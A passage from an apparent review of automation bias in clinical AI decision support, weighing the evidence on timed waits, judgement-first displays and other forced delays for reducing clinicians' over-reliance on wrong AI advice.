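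The team counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for one type of DNA sequencing. Of the 560 estimates with AI, 38 (about 7%) replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one that matched the AI's. Another 29 replaced a wrong answer with a correct one. Although harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones, the mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

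The 7% figure is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. The share of correct answers that experts gave up when the AI was wrong must therefore be higher. But some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. These estimates are imprecise, and an expert who says 23% one week and 28% a fortnight later has crossed the cutoff without the AI's influence. A second round without AI would have shown how often that happens.

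The countdown did not make harmful switches more frequent, as 19 occurred under time pressure and 19 without it. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. But with 19 cases in each group and a lot of variation among them, that difference could easily be due to chance.

There is better evidence that time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI. On average, they moved 48% of the way from their own first estimate to the AI's without the countdown and 54% of the way with it, a statistically significant difference. At these rates, someone who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 60% would answer 39% without the countdown and 42% with it. Neither 48% nor 54% is obviously too high, since averaging is the best way to combine two equally good, independent estimates.

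Whether people see advice before or after making their own judgement seems to matter more when they are in a hurry. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had 316 laypeople solve logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. Under time pressure, people followed wrong advice more when it appeared at the start than when it appeared after they had answered. The team did not see this difference without time pressure. In another experiment, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without a timer. Once they had worked under time pressure, their behaviour stayed much the same after the timer disappeared. If clinicians' habits are equally persistent, a pause of a few seconds may not change how they have learned to work on busy shifts.

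Removing a countdown is also different from adding a wait. As Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, time pressure in pathology usually comes from the number of specimens, not from a time limit on each one. A 10-second wait on each of 40 cases adds up to almost seven minutes. Unless the pathologist uses that time to study the images, the rest of the work becomes more rushed, and so perhaps more dependent on the AI.

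### Looking without seeing

Some people open the information that shows the advice is wrong and follow the advice anyway. Researchers described this "looking but not seeing" effect in studies of automated control systems before Lyell and colleagues ran their 2017 prescribing experiment with 120 medical students. With the software switched off, the students missed the planted prescribing error in 49% of scenarios. They missed it in 8% when the software flagged it, and in 78% when the software flagged a safe drug instead. After a false alarm, they left out the safe drug in 64% of scenarios, compared with 7% when the software was off.

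The students had a drug reference built into the system. The researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, later used the system's logs to see who had checked. Students who opened the relevant page generally made fewer errors. But when the software failed to flag the prescribing error, 46% missed it despite opening the page they needed to identify it. Among those who looked up the drug behind a false alarm, 46% still did not prescribe it.

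Lack of time is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers set no time limit. The students spent 34% of their time in the drug reference when the software was off, 27% when its advice was wrong and 18% when its advice was right. Those who missed prescribing errors spent 25% of their time there, against 28% for those who caught them. They also had a lower cognitive load, or put less mental effort into the task, which suggests that they were making too little effort rather than being overwhelmed. However, the team found no such difference in cognitive load for errors that followed false alarms.

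Even with the software off, 35% of students missed the error despite opening the right page. Wrong advice therefore added about 11 percentage points, and much of the rest may reflect difficulty applying drug information to a patient.

These students already had time, so a timed wait would not have been enough. Forcing them to open the drug reference would not have been enough either, since many of those who erred had opened it. A hard stop might have worked better if it had required them to use the information, for instance by naming the condition that makes the drug unsafe and stating whether the patient has it.

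### Not knowing enough to spot the error

Some clinicians will not recognise wrong advice however long they look at it. A doctor who has never learned that two drugs interact can't work it out by thinking for another 30 seconds. The doctor could use the time to look it up or ask a pharmacist, but would first need some reason to suspect a problem. Waiting is also unlikely to teach radiologists how much weight to give an AI's probability, or to reduce the fear of liability that leads a clinician to follow a doubtful flag.

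Experience seems to offer some protection, as it did in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced participants relied less on AI. They estimated that someone with more than 15 years in the field would close about 18 percentage points less of the gap between their own answer and the AI's than an equally confident person with under five years. But only two of the 28 participants had under five years.

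Better information can reduce automation bias even when extra time does not. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a mammography study that tested heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. Among junior readers, the heatmaps cut the rate of automation bias from 41.7% to 20.0%. Senior readers using heatmaps still made a biased decision in about one in six manipulated cases. Pesapane warns that a heatmap shows where the AI found something but not why, so it can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

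### Two theories of why people do not check

Dual-process theory distinguishes between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. People think fast by default and rely on shortcuts, which might include accepting whatever the computer suggests. Slow thinking can override the shortcut if something prompts the person to think slowly. Buçinca and colleagues based their cognitive forcing designs on this theory.

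*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefits, perhaps without being aware of it. If checking is laborious and the AI is usually right, accepting its answer is a reasonable way to save effort. If this account is correct, people should check more when checking gets easier or when a correct answer is worth more to them.

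The team tested this in five studies with 731 online participants, most of whom had to find the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the hardest mazes, people followed wrong suggestions less often when the AI highlighted its route on the maze, so they could see it pass through a wall. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to check and did not help. When the part of the route beyond the wall appeared in a different colour, nobody followed the wrong suggestions, although only 15 people saw that version. People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

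The cost-benefit account can be extended to a forced pause. Suppose checking takes t seconds and some mental effort. Without a pause, a clinician checks if

p × V > effort + w × t

Here p is the chance that checking will catch an error, V is the value of catching it and w is the value of a second of the clinician's time. Now suppose the system imposes a pause of T seconds, during which the clinician can check but can't move on. The pause costs the same T seconds whether or not the clinician checks, so checking costs extra time only if it takes longer than the pause:

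p × V > effort + w × max(0, t − T)

If checking takes 20 seconds, a clinician can do it during a 30-second pause without adding any more time. If it takes three minutes, because the clinician has to search old records or phone a colleague, the same pause only cuts the extra time from 180 seconds to 150. In both cases, checking takes as much effort as it would without the pause. The pause also does little if p is very small, as it will be when the AI is rarely wrong.

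Dual-process theory leads to a more hopeful prediction. If people fail to check because nothing has prompted slow thinking, a pause might help even when checking is laborious. But the theory does not imply that extra time will prompt it.

Under both theories, a judgement-first display should work better than a plain wait. In dual-process terms, it gives people a task that calls for deliberate thought. In cost-benefit terms, people have already done most of the work by the time they see the AI's answer, so accepting it without thinking saves them little. Vasconcelos and colleagues give a similar explanation of cognitive forcing, which they think makes relying on the AI more effortful. Either way, the benefit disappears if people can enter a token answer.

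The evidence does not settle which theory is better. In some scenarios, Lyell and colleagues interrupted the students' viewing of drug information with a dose calculation. When the advice was wrong, the students missed the prescribing error in 79% of scenarios, whether or not they were interrupted. This counts against the idea that any interruption will prompt careful thought, though a calculation may be too distracting to count as a pause for reflection. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did no better when offered a bonus for accuracy, which is hard to explain on the cost-benefit account. Perhaps they were already trying as hard as they could.

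An experiment could separate the two theories by varying both the pause and the difficulty of checking. Doctors might review drug alerts with or without a 20-second pause, with the relevant blood test either shown beside the alert or hard to find in the patient's record. If the pause reduced over-reliance only when the test was beside the alert, that would support the cost-benefit account. A similar reduction in both cases would support dual-process theory.

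For now, the cost-benefit account seems more useful to designers, because they can use it to predict when a pause is likely to fail. It also fits the finding that the students with unlimited time still put in little effort. But its main support comes from laypeople solving mazes, where a wrong answer visibly crosses a wall, and clinical errors are seldom that easy to see.

### Matching the delays to the causes

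The table shows the expected effect of each delay on each cause. These are predictions from the evidence and theories above, not measured effects.

| Cause | Timed wait | Judgement-first display | Minimum review time | Hard stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching less when the AI marks nothing | Helps if the clinician searches while waiting | Likely to help | Unlikely to help, as there is no advice to review | No help, as no alert appears |
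| Time pressure | May help with this patient but leaves less time for others | Prompts an independent answer but adds work | May help with this patient but leaves less time for others | Usually adds to the pressure |
| Anchoring on the AI's answer | Helps if the clinician forms a view while waiting | Likely to help, but may anchor the clinician on a wrong first answer | May help a little | Depends on the step |
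| Looking without seeing | Little help | May help by exposing a conflict with the AI | Little help | Helps if the clinician must use the information |
| Checking costs too much time or effort | Saves time only on checks that don't need the AI's answer | Makes the clinician do much of the work first | Helps if the check is quick and easy | Helps if the step makes checking easier |
| Lack of knowledge | No help | No help | No help | No help from the pause itself, though a required call to a pharmacist could supply the knowledge |

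## Timed waits: whether extra time alone improves decisions

The argument for a timed wait depends on what people do before the advice appears. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to form a hypothesis about the answer while they waited, then check whether the AI's explanation supported it. For example, a radiologist who spends 30 seconds on a chest X-ray and decides it is normal may look again if the AI then marks a nodule, because the mark contradicts that reading. A radiologist who spent the 30 seconds reading email has no opinion to compare with the AI's, and may accept the mark as readily as if there had been no wait.

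Even diligent clinicians need time to form a hypothesis. The breast-screening readers in Taib and colleagues' study spent a median of 25 seconds on a mammogram with no AI marks, so a 30-second wait would cover a full reading. Written cases take longer. In *The etiology of diagnostic errors* (2014), Norman, Sherbino and colleagues asked Canadian residents to diagnose cases as quickly as they could without making mistakes, and the residents still took 69 seconds per case. With a 30-second wait, the AI's answer would have arrived less than halfway through. The residents might have had a tentative diagnosis by then, but they would have reached it without all the evidence. A longer wait would fix this, but it would also delay every case that the doctor could settle in ten seconds.

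### People who used a slower algorithm

The experiments that inspired the timed wait had encouraging results. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) had people, some online and some in person, make simple visual judgements with advice from an algorithm. Different groups received the advice at different speeds, and those who received it more slowly followed good algorithms more and bad ones "somewhat less".

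Slowness led people to follow the good algorithms more without following the bad ones more, which is the pattern a timed wait should produce. If it had only made people more trusting, they would have followed the bad algorithms more too, and if it had only annoyed them, they would have followed the good ones less. In interviews, participants said they used the wait to think about the task and to compare how they and the algorithm had arrived at their estimates. Park (2020), in *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, calls this deliberate thinking. However, participants may have overstated to interviewers how carefully they thought during the wait.

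This finding is about telling good algorithms from bad ones, however, not telling right answers from wrong ones given by a single algorithm. Someone who has had time to make an estimate can notice over several rounds that an algorithm is usually far off, and then discount it. Hospitals are unlikely to buy such an algorithm. Their clinicians have the harder task of catching occasional mistakes by a tool they have learned to trust. The drop in following bad algorithms was also the weaker half of Park's result.

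### A 30-second wait among three forcing designs

Buçinca and colleagues did study single wrong answers. Their 199 participants were American adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For each picture of a meal, participants were asked to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. Each choice came from a list of about ten, so someone guessing would have chosen the right ingredient to remove about 10% of the time and got both choices right about 1% of the time.

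The simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace in 75% of meals. In the other 25%, it suggested replacing the ingredient with the second-most carbohydrates, which was already a low-carbohydrate food. Anyone who knew that rice has more carbohydrates than broccoli could in principle have caught the error.

Some participants had no AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation at once, sometimes with a note on the AI's confidence. The rest used one of three cognitive forcing designs: the 30-second timed wait, a judgement-first display, or a display that showed the suggestion only to people who clicked a button to ask for it. Each participant answered two blocks of questions, each with a different design.

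The table shows results for the forcing designs as a group. The percentages are adjusted averages, so the columns do not add up exactly.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: removed the ingredient it suggested | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: removed the correct ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: removed some other ingredient | n/a | 27% | 26% |
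| All questions: removed the correct ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All questions: both choices correct | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design chose the correct ingredient more than three times as often as people who saw the advice at once. They still did much worse than people with no AI, who were right 49% of the time on the same meals. When both choices had to be right, the forcing designs still raised accuracy on these meals from 3% to 9%, compared with 18% with no AI. By that measure, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant.

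The forcing designs helped on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, but accuracy over all questions did not improve, probably because the designs did some harm on the rest. Buçinca and colleagues do not report accuracy for the questions on which the AI was right, but it can be estimated from their other figures. Each block had 12 scored questions, and the AI was wrong on three of them. When people saw the advice at once, they got an average of about 0.2 of those three right and 6.5 of the other nine. With a forcing design, they got about 0.8 and 6.0. The loss of roughly half a question where the AI was right is too small, and the calculation too rough, to be sure that it was real. But such a loss would be expected if forcing made people rely on themselves more without making them much better at telling good advice from bad.

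These results do not isolate the effect of the wait. The team found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, but the experiment was too small to detect any but large differences. On average, about 44 people used each design, and each person saw three wrong suggestions, giving about 130 decisions per design. The wait could have been the most effective of the three or had no effect. If it had no effect, the other two designs must have raised correct choices by an average of about 28 percentage points to produce the average gain of 19 across all three, which is high but possible.

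The experiment also did not record what people did while they waited. They saw the message "AI is processing the image", which explained the delay but did not suggest that they use the time. The proposed mechanism, that people form a hypothesis and then test it, is therefore still a guess, even for the people in this experiment.

The forcing designs helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues split participants at the median by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among those above the median, a forcing design cut the rate of following wrong suggestions from 77% to 57%. Among those below it, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. The team concludes that forcing mainly benefits people who enjoy effortful thinking. That seems a little strong, because the share who removed the correct ingredient rose by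 21 points in one group and 17 in the other. The groups differed more clearly on the stricter test of both choices, where the first improved from 2% to 11% and the second from 3% to about 6%. Doctors may well resemble the first group, though they may be less inclined to think hard after reading dozens of scans in a day.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale) than the designs that showed the advice immediately (2.64). They also liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, although those differences could be due to chance.

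### Whether slow advice seems better or worse

A wait may change what people think of the AI as well as what they think of the case. They may follow the advice more if they take slowness as a sign of careful work, or less if they take it as a sign that the system is struggling. Neither reaction involves thinking about the patient, and both would affect right and wrong advice alike.

Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven studies with 1,928 people and found that people trust an algorithm's predictions less when they are slow. In the first two studies, about 600 online workers imagined predicting how well students would do at university or how many boxes of a product a company would sell. They read that a colleague, or an algorithm, had made some predictions "immediately" and others "after a long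 pause". They rated the colleague's slow predictions as more accurate than the fast ones, but the algorithm's slow predictions as less accurate. The differences for the algorithm were small, at 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Efendić and colleagues suggest that people take slowness as a sign of effort, whether the predictor is a person or a machine. People think prediction is difficult for humans but easy for algorithms, so they expect extra effort to improve a human's prediction but see it as useless, and possibly a sign of a problem, in an algorithm. In a further study that paid people for good sports predictions, participants were also more willing to rely on a quick algorithm than on a slow one.

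Other experiments found the opposite. In *The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion* (Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues, 2023), 116 students received advice from an AI in a laboratory, with money at stake. Students who waited longer for the advice showed less algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice because it comes from an algorithm. This held whether the task called for quick or slow thinking.

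In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 American participants use a chatbot for tasks such as writing a slogan or advising a distracted coworker. The first word of each answer appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and each person had the same wait throughout. On a seven-point scale, people rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. They also found the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 against 6.19). But people with longer waits did not trust the information more, and they sent about as many requests and copied the answers about as often.

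These findings conflict less than they seem to. Participants in Efendić and colleagues' first two studies read about fast and slow predictions from the same source, so a slow one stood out. Tan's participants each saw only one speed. The task probably matters too. Efendić and colleagues expected slowness to help an algorithm when people think its task is difficult, and advice for a struggling coworker may seem harder for a machine than a sales forecast. By 2026, people had also become used to chatbots with a slower "thinking" mode that gives better answers. In Tan's experiment, 43 of the 140 people who noticed a delay described it as the AI thinking or processing.

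How a hospital applies a timed wait could affect how clinicians interpret it. If every piece of advice takes 20 seconds, they will probably get used to it, as they would to a slow computer. If the system delays only some advice, they may suspect that the AI found those cases difficult. That suspicion would be useful if the system delayed the cases in which the AI was least certain, but it would mislead clinicians if the system instead delayed those in which a mistake would do the most harm.

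The message on the screen during the wait may also matter. "AI is processing the image" encourages people to think that the machine is working hard on their behalf, and it is untrue if the AI has already finished. A hospital could instead display "The AI's reading will appear in 30 seconds. Please review the image first." This would be accurate and would tell the clinician what the time is for, though the clinician would then be getting an instruction as well as extra time.

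How text appears may matter more than how long it takes. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied votes on a French government website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. The site sometimes showed a stored answer all at once instead of having the chatbot write a new one word by word. Across 265 texts that appeared both ways, the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared word by word and 29% when it appeared all at once. Visitors also called the instant version superficial or incorrect more often.

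Slower answers won no more votes than faster ones when both appeared gradually on screen. Visitors seem to have rewarded seeing an answer being written, not the wait itself. Chen and colleagues relate this to the labour illusion, the finding that people value a service more when they can see work going on. If so, a system that slowly writes out its reasoning in front of a doctor might make a wrong diagnosis more convincing, while a plain wait followed by a complete answer might make it less convincing. However, these were casual visitors choosing between two answers, and a doctor with one answer and a patient may react differently.

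Slow answers also led people to ask fewer questions. Each doubling of the wait for the first exchange lowered the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points. A follow-up question such as "What would argue against this diagnosis?" is one of the easier ways for a doctor to check a chatbot's advice, so delaying every reply could discourage some of the checking that the delay is meant to promote.

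Only five of the 140 people who noticed a delay in Tan and colleagues' experiment described using it productively, for instance to reread the instructions or plan the next question. All five had waited 9 seconds rather than 20. The survey asked how the delay had affected their use and opinion of the chatbot, not how they had spent the time, so the real number may be higher. Someone waiting for a chatbot to write a slogan also has less to think about than someone looking at an X-ray. Still, so few reports of productive use are a poor sign for a design that relies on people to find their own use for the delay. Nearly a fifth of those who waited 20 seconds for every answer said they had not noticed any delay.

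### Doctors who took longer without AI

Since long before AI advice became common, medical educators have argued over whether doctors would make fewer diagnostic errors if they slowed down. One side holds that they would, because many errors come from fast, intuitive thinking. Norman and colleagues tested this on residents who had just taken the second part of the Canadian licensing examination. In 2010, they told 96 residents to diagnose 20 computer-based cases as quickly as possible without making mistakes. In 2011, they told 108 others to be careful, thorough and reflective in diagnosing the same cases.

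The careful group took 89 seconds per case, 20 seconds longer than the quick group, and its accuracy was 45.0%, compared with 44.5%. Over the 20 cases, each careful resident spent almost seven extra minutes for an average gain of a tenth of a case, which could be due to chance. The two groups came from different years, so a difference in ability could have hidden some benefit from the extra time, but it would be a coincidence if the difference cancelled the benefit almost exactly.

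Both groups spent an average of 17 seconds longer on the cases they got wrong. Hard cases probably take more time and also produce more errors, so this does not mean that thinking longer leads to mistakes. Slower residents might also be weaker, but Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, found the same pattern within individuals. Their 117 residents in the Netherlands and the United States took an average of 115 seconds to reach a correct diagnosis and 129 seconds to reach a wrong one.

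Studies of emergency doctors found similar results. Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues had already found that time pressure alone did not cause more errors. In *Disrupting diagnostic reasoning* (2015), they also tested residents and emergency physicians with interruptions, which ICE Blog's *Diagnostic Reasoning* describes as unrelated medical trivia and overhead pages. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, neither slower conditions nor freedom from interruptions made the doctors more accurate. The review also cites a randomised trial in which a slow-down strategy did not help trainees or senior doctors with cases written to mislead them.

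Extra time seems not to have helped unaided doctors, but it might help doctors with AI advice, because they can make a different kind of error. A resident who misdiagnoses a case alone has often reached the limit of what they know, and *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that gaps in knowledge cause diagnostic failures about as often as biases do. A doctor who follows wrong AI advice may have known enough to get the case right, as some of the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment evidently did before they switched to the AI's estimate. A wait before the AI's answer appears could give such a doctor time to think of the right answer and make them more likely to keep it.

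Staal and colleagues' experiment offers weak evidence that errors prompted by a suggestion may be quicker than errors from ignorance, and so easier to prevent with a delay. Before diagnosing the cases, the residents reviewed similar ones with a different diagnosis, which was intended to bias them. This failed overall, but it may have worked in the few cases where residents wrongly repeated the earlier diagnosis. Residents who made other mistakes took 136 seconds, while those who repeated the earlier diagnosis took 115, the same as those who were correct. Only 28 residents made such errors, and the difference was not statistically significant.

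In this literature, wrong suggestions from researchers are the closest substitute for an AI's mistakes. *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses* reports an experiment that tracked residents' eye movements as they read cases with a suggested diagnosis. When residents corrected a wrong suggestion, they had spent longer looking at the information that pointed to the right diagnosis. Residents who failed to correct it had not. Either the longer look helped them find the error, or they looked longer because they had already sensed one. In both cases, the time mattered because they spent it on the relevant information. A 30-second wait can keep a clinician in front of the record but cannot direct their attention to the relevant information, such as a potassium level.

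### Giving doctors something to do with the time

Several trials tried to teach doctors how to think more carefully rather than just telling them to slow down. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, gave 145 final-year medical students at McMaster University in Canada a 90-minute seminar on two common biases: ending the search after finding a first diagnosis, and settling on a common disease when the patient has a rare one. A control group of 46 students had the same time for private study.

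More than three weeks later, both groups took a test that included cases designed to trigger these biases. In the cases with two diagnoses, 52% of trained students and 48% of the others searched for the second. In the cases with a rare disease, 45% of each group identified it. Students in both groups also wrongly identified a second diagnosis in most of the cases that had only one, so they were perhaps too willing to keep searching.

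Despite its title, the trial by Sherbino and colleagues is not evidence against a forced delay, because nothing on the test made students pause. Its "cognitive forcing strategies" are habits that students were supposed to apply by themselves, weeks after a lesson. The groups were also unequal, and the team did not assign students at random. With groups of these sizes, the trial would probably have missed an improvement of much less than 20 percentage points.

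A more promising approach gives the doctor a fixed procedure to follow during the case. Mamede and colleagues developed deliberate reflection, in which the doctor tests one diagnosis against the case before moving on to the next. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* explains that the doctor must look for evidence against each diagnosis, including expected symptoms that the patient lacks. For example, a doctor who suspects pneumonia would have to note that the patient has no fever. This procedure is hard to follow without thinking about the patient, whereas a doctor can sit through a timed wait without doing so.

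Mamede and colleagues found that this kind of reflection helped residents with complex cases. It is unclear how much of the benefit came from the procedure and how much from the extra time it takes. Norman's result makes time alone an unlikely explanation, since 20 more seconds and a general instruction to reflect made no difference. But reflecting on several diagnoses takes much longer than 20 seconds, so time alone could still explain the benefit.

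Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly (2016), in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, reviewed the trials up to that point and found that guided reflection and cognitive forcing improved reasoning most consistently, but they wanted better methods and more varied participants before anyone made firm recommendations. The group's own later experiment, *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, supported this caution, since guided reflection did not make the students' diagnoses more accurate.

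The contrast between residents and students fits the idea that reflection works only when people have relevant knowledge to reflect on. A review by Norman, Monteiro and colleagues also supports this idea, finding that teaching doctors to recognise biases did not reduce errors, while helping them reorganise what they know had small but consistent benefits. If so, a delay should most help experienced clinicians working in their own specialty. But they may also need it least, because several studies found that experienced readers follow wrong AI advice less often.

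### Time-outs

Surgical teams already use a mandatory pause called a time-out, in which they stop before or during an operation to work through a checklist. *The medical pause* (Lee, Szulewski and colleagues, 2021) cites studies in which time-outs reduced deaths and complications, and other work suggesting that a pause of only ten seconds can improve how a trained team handles an emergency. The paper suggests that a pause can briefly relieve an overloaded doctor, perhaps with a deep breath, and then free up attention for reviewing what the team has done and what it should do next.

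This is better evidence for pauses than anything from the diagnostic trials, but the pause comes with a checklist, a team and training. A surgeon in a time-out has to state which operation the patient is about to have, and a colleague can object, whereas a radiologist waiting for a progress bar has no question to answer and no colleague to object. Relaxation is the one benefit that a bare wait might share, but an unexplained delay seems unlikely to relax anyone on a busy shift.

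Lee and colleagues also think doctors should learn when to pause, because a badly timed pause can do harm. There may be no time to pause in an emergency caesarean, and one person's pause can disrupt the rest of the team. Choosing when to pause takes expertise, so they would have supervisors decide for beginners and gradually hand over control.

Leaving clinicians to decide when to take extra time is unreliable because people often don't know when they are wrong. In Staal and colleagues' study, residents wanted to consult other sources in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that was not significant. Their average confidence was almost unrelated to their average accuracy. A resident who paused only when in doubt would therefore not pause on many of the cases that needed it. A mandatory wait avoids this problem but slows down every case, including the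 majority in which the clinician and the AI are both right.

### An experiment that would isolate the wait

None of the experiments above tested a timed wait on clinicians using AI. Park and Buçinca enforced a delay, but their participants were making visual judgements or choosing ingredients. The trials with doctors mostly changed the instructions and let the doctors decide how much longer to take. Norman's careful residents, for instance, could stop after 40 seconds if they felt sure.

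An experiment could separate the time from the instruction by assigning clinicians at random to four versions of the same tool:

| | No instruction | Instruction to form a view first |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown at once | Ordinary practice | Effect of the instruction |
| Advice after 30 seconds | Effect of the wait | Effect of both |

If the wait alone reduced over-reliance, clinicians would be using the time without prompting, as Park's participants said they did. If only the wait and the instruction together worked, the wait would be useful mainly because it made the instruction hard to ignore. A fifth group with no AI would show how accurate clinicians are unaided, without anyone having to record a first judgement. The researchers would also need enough cases in which the AI was right, since Buçinca's figures suggest any harm would show up in those cases.

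From the evidence so far, I expect the wait alone to have a small effect and the combination to have a somewhat larger one.

Thirty seconds is enough to look at an image, but the people who waited in Tan's experiment rarely used the time. Doctors who chose to spend an extra 20 seconds did not benefit.

Even less evidence supports a minimum review time. The advice is already on the screen, so the clinician cannot form an independent hypothesis, and any benefit has to come from checking the advice. In the most relevant result, Rastogi and colleagues found that extra time reduced anchoring on an AI's visible answer among paid online workers. Hospitals use a 2.5-second delay in some ordering systems, but it prompts clinicians to check the patient's identity, not an AI's advice.

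Before it has any data on errors, a hospital trying either design could check how clinicians use the delay. Image viewers and electronic records can log whether a clinician scrolls through the scan, opens the laboratory results or switches to another window. If most clinicians switch to another window, they are not using the delay to test a hypothesis, and a longer one is unlikely to help.

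## Holding AI advice until the clinician has recorded a judgement

A judgement-first display shows the clinician the case without the AI's answer. The clinician records a judgement, such as a yes or no, a probability or a list of possible diagnoses. The software then reveals the AI's answer, and the clinician keeps or changes the first judgement. Radiologists who do a second reading already work in roughly this order.

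Recording a judgement first is meant to stop the clinician from anchoring on the AI's advice. If a radiologist has already entered a 30% chance of pneumonia, an AI estimate of 80% is a second opinion, and the gap is a reason to look at the X-ray again.

But the radiologist may now be anchored on 30%. Changing it means admitting a mistake and reopening a case that seemed finished. Fogliato and colleagues compare the effort of reopening a case to that of returning to a task after an interruption. They also cite research in which people felt more regret about decisions they had reversed, even though the reversals led to better outcomes.

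Answering first doesn't fully protect people from bad advice either. The general practitioners who assessed skin lesions all answered first, and their diagnoses still became much less accurate after they saw wrong advice.

### Better discrimination or lower reliance

A judgement-first display could reduce over-reliance in two ways. Clinicians might become better at telling right advice from wrong (better discrimination), or they might follow less advice, whether right or wrong (lower reliance).

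Clinicians who become more cautious about all advice can look as if they have become better at telling right advice from wrong. In the invented example of 1,000 patients, delay A cut the share of wrong advice that clinicians followed from 60% to 40%, and the share of right advice only from 95% to 90%. General caution would produce nearly the same pattern. Suppose clinicians follow any advice that looks plausible enough to pass a certain threshold. Most right advice looks very plausible, so it passes even if they raise the threshold. More of the wrong advice is borderline, so a higher threshold excludes more of it, although the clinicians are no better at judging plausibility.

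Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions of this kind, separates the two effects with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. If people follow right and wrong advice equally often, d′ is 0. It rises as they get better at telling the two apart, and stays the same if they only become more cautious. In the example, d′ is 1.39 with no delay, 1.53 with delay A and 1.85 with delay B. Delay A therefore works mainly by making people more cautious, while delay B mainly helps them tell right advice from wrong. The measure assumes that the plausibility of advice follows a bell curve, with the same spread for right and wrong advice, so small differences in d′ mean little.

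Buçinca and colleagues also tested a display that showed advice only after people had recorded their own judgement, but they pooled its results with those of two other designs. Three other experiments give enough detail to calculate d′ for advice shown after a first answer and for advice shown from the start.

### Three experiments with right and wrong advice counted separately

In Fogliato's experiment, 11 veterinary radiologists saw the AI's estimates from the start, and eight others had to record their own answers before seeing them. Final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the first group and 89% in the second. The gap is small partly because most of the 33 possible findings are absent from any one X-ray, and radiologists and the AI easily agree on those absences. When the AI flagged a finding as present, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

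The AI flagged a finding whenever its estimate reached 60%, so comparing reports just below and just above that cutoff can test for anchoring. The evidence is nearly as strong on both sides, so a sharp rise in reports at the cutoff probably comes from the flag. Among radiologists who saw the flags from the start, reports rose from 20% just below the cutoff to 48% just above it. Among those who answered before seeing the flags, they rose from 25% to 40%. The flag can't explain much of this second rise, because these radiologists hardly ever changed an answer after seeing it. The rise may reflect real differences between the X-rays on either side of the cutoff, in which case the flag accounts for only about half of the 28-point rise in the other group.

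The flags had little effect on findings that needed immediate care. Radiologists reported 67% of these when they saw the flag from the start and 65% when they answered first. For less serious findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Perhaps radiologists looked harder for anything that might kill the dog, whatever the AI showed. However, the team decided to make this comparison only after seeing the main results.

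The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and switched to the AI's answer in about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with it. They could have skipped the first step but seem to have taken it seriously, since they added only about 50 of their roughly 1,500 findings after seeing the AI.

In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested eight practising radiologists from the United States, Turkey and Italy on MRI scans for prostate cancer. In the first round, each radiologist diagnosed 75 patients, saw the AI's diagnosis with an outline of any suspected tumour, and then gave a final diagnosis. At least 30 days later, they each diagnosed 100 patients, half of them repeats, with the AI's diagnosis visible from the start. Biopsies had established which patients had cancer.

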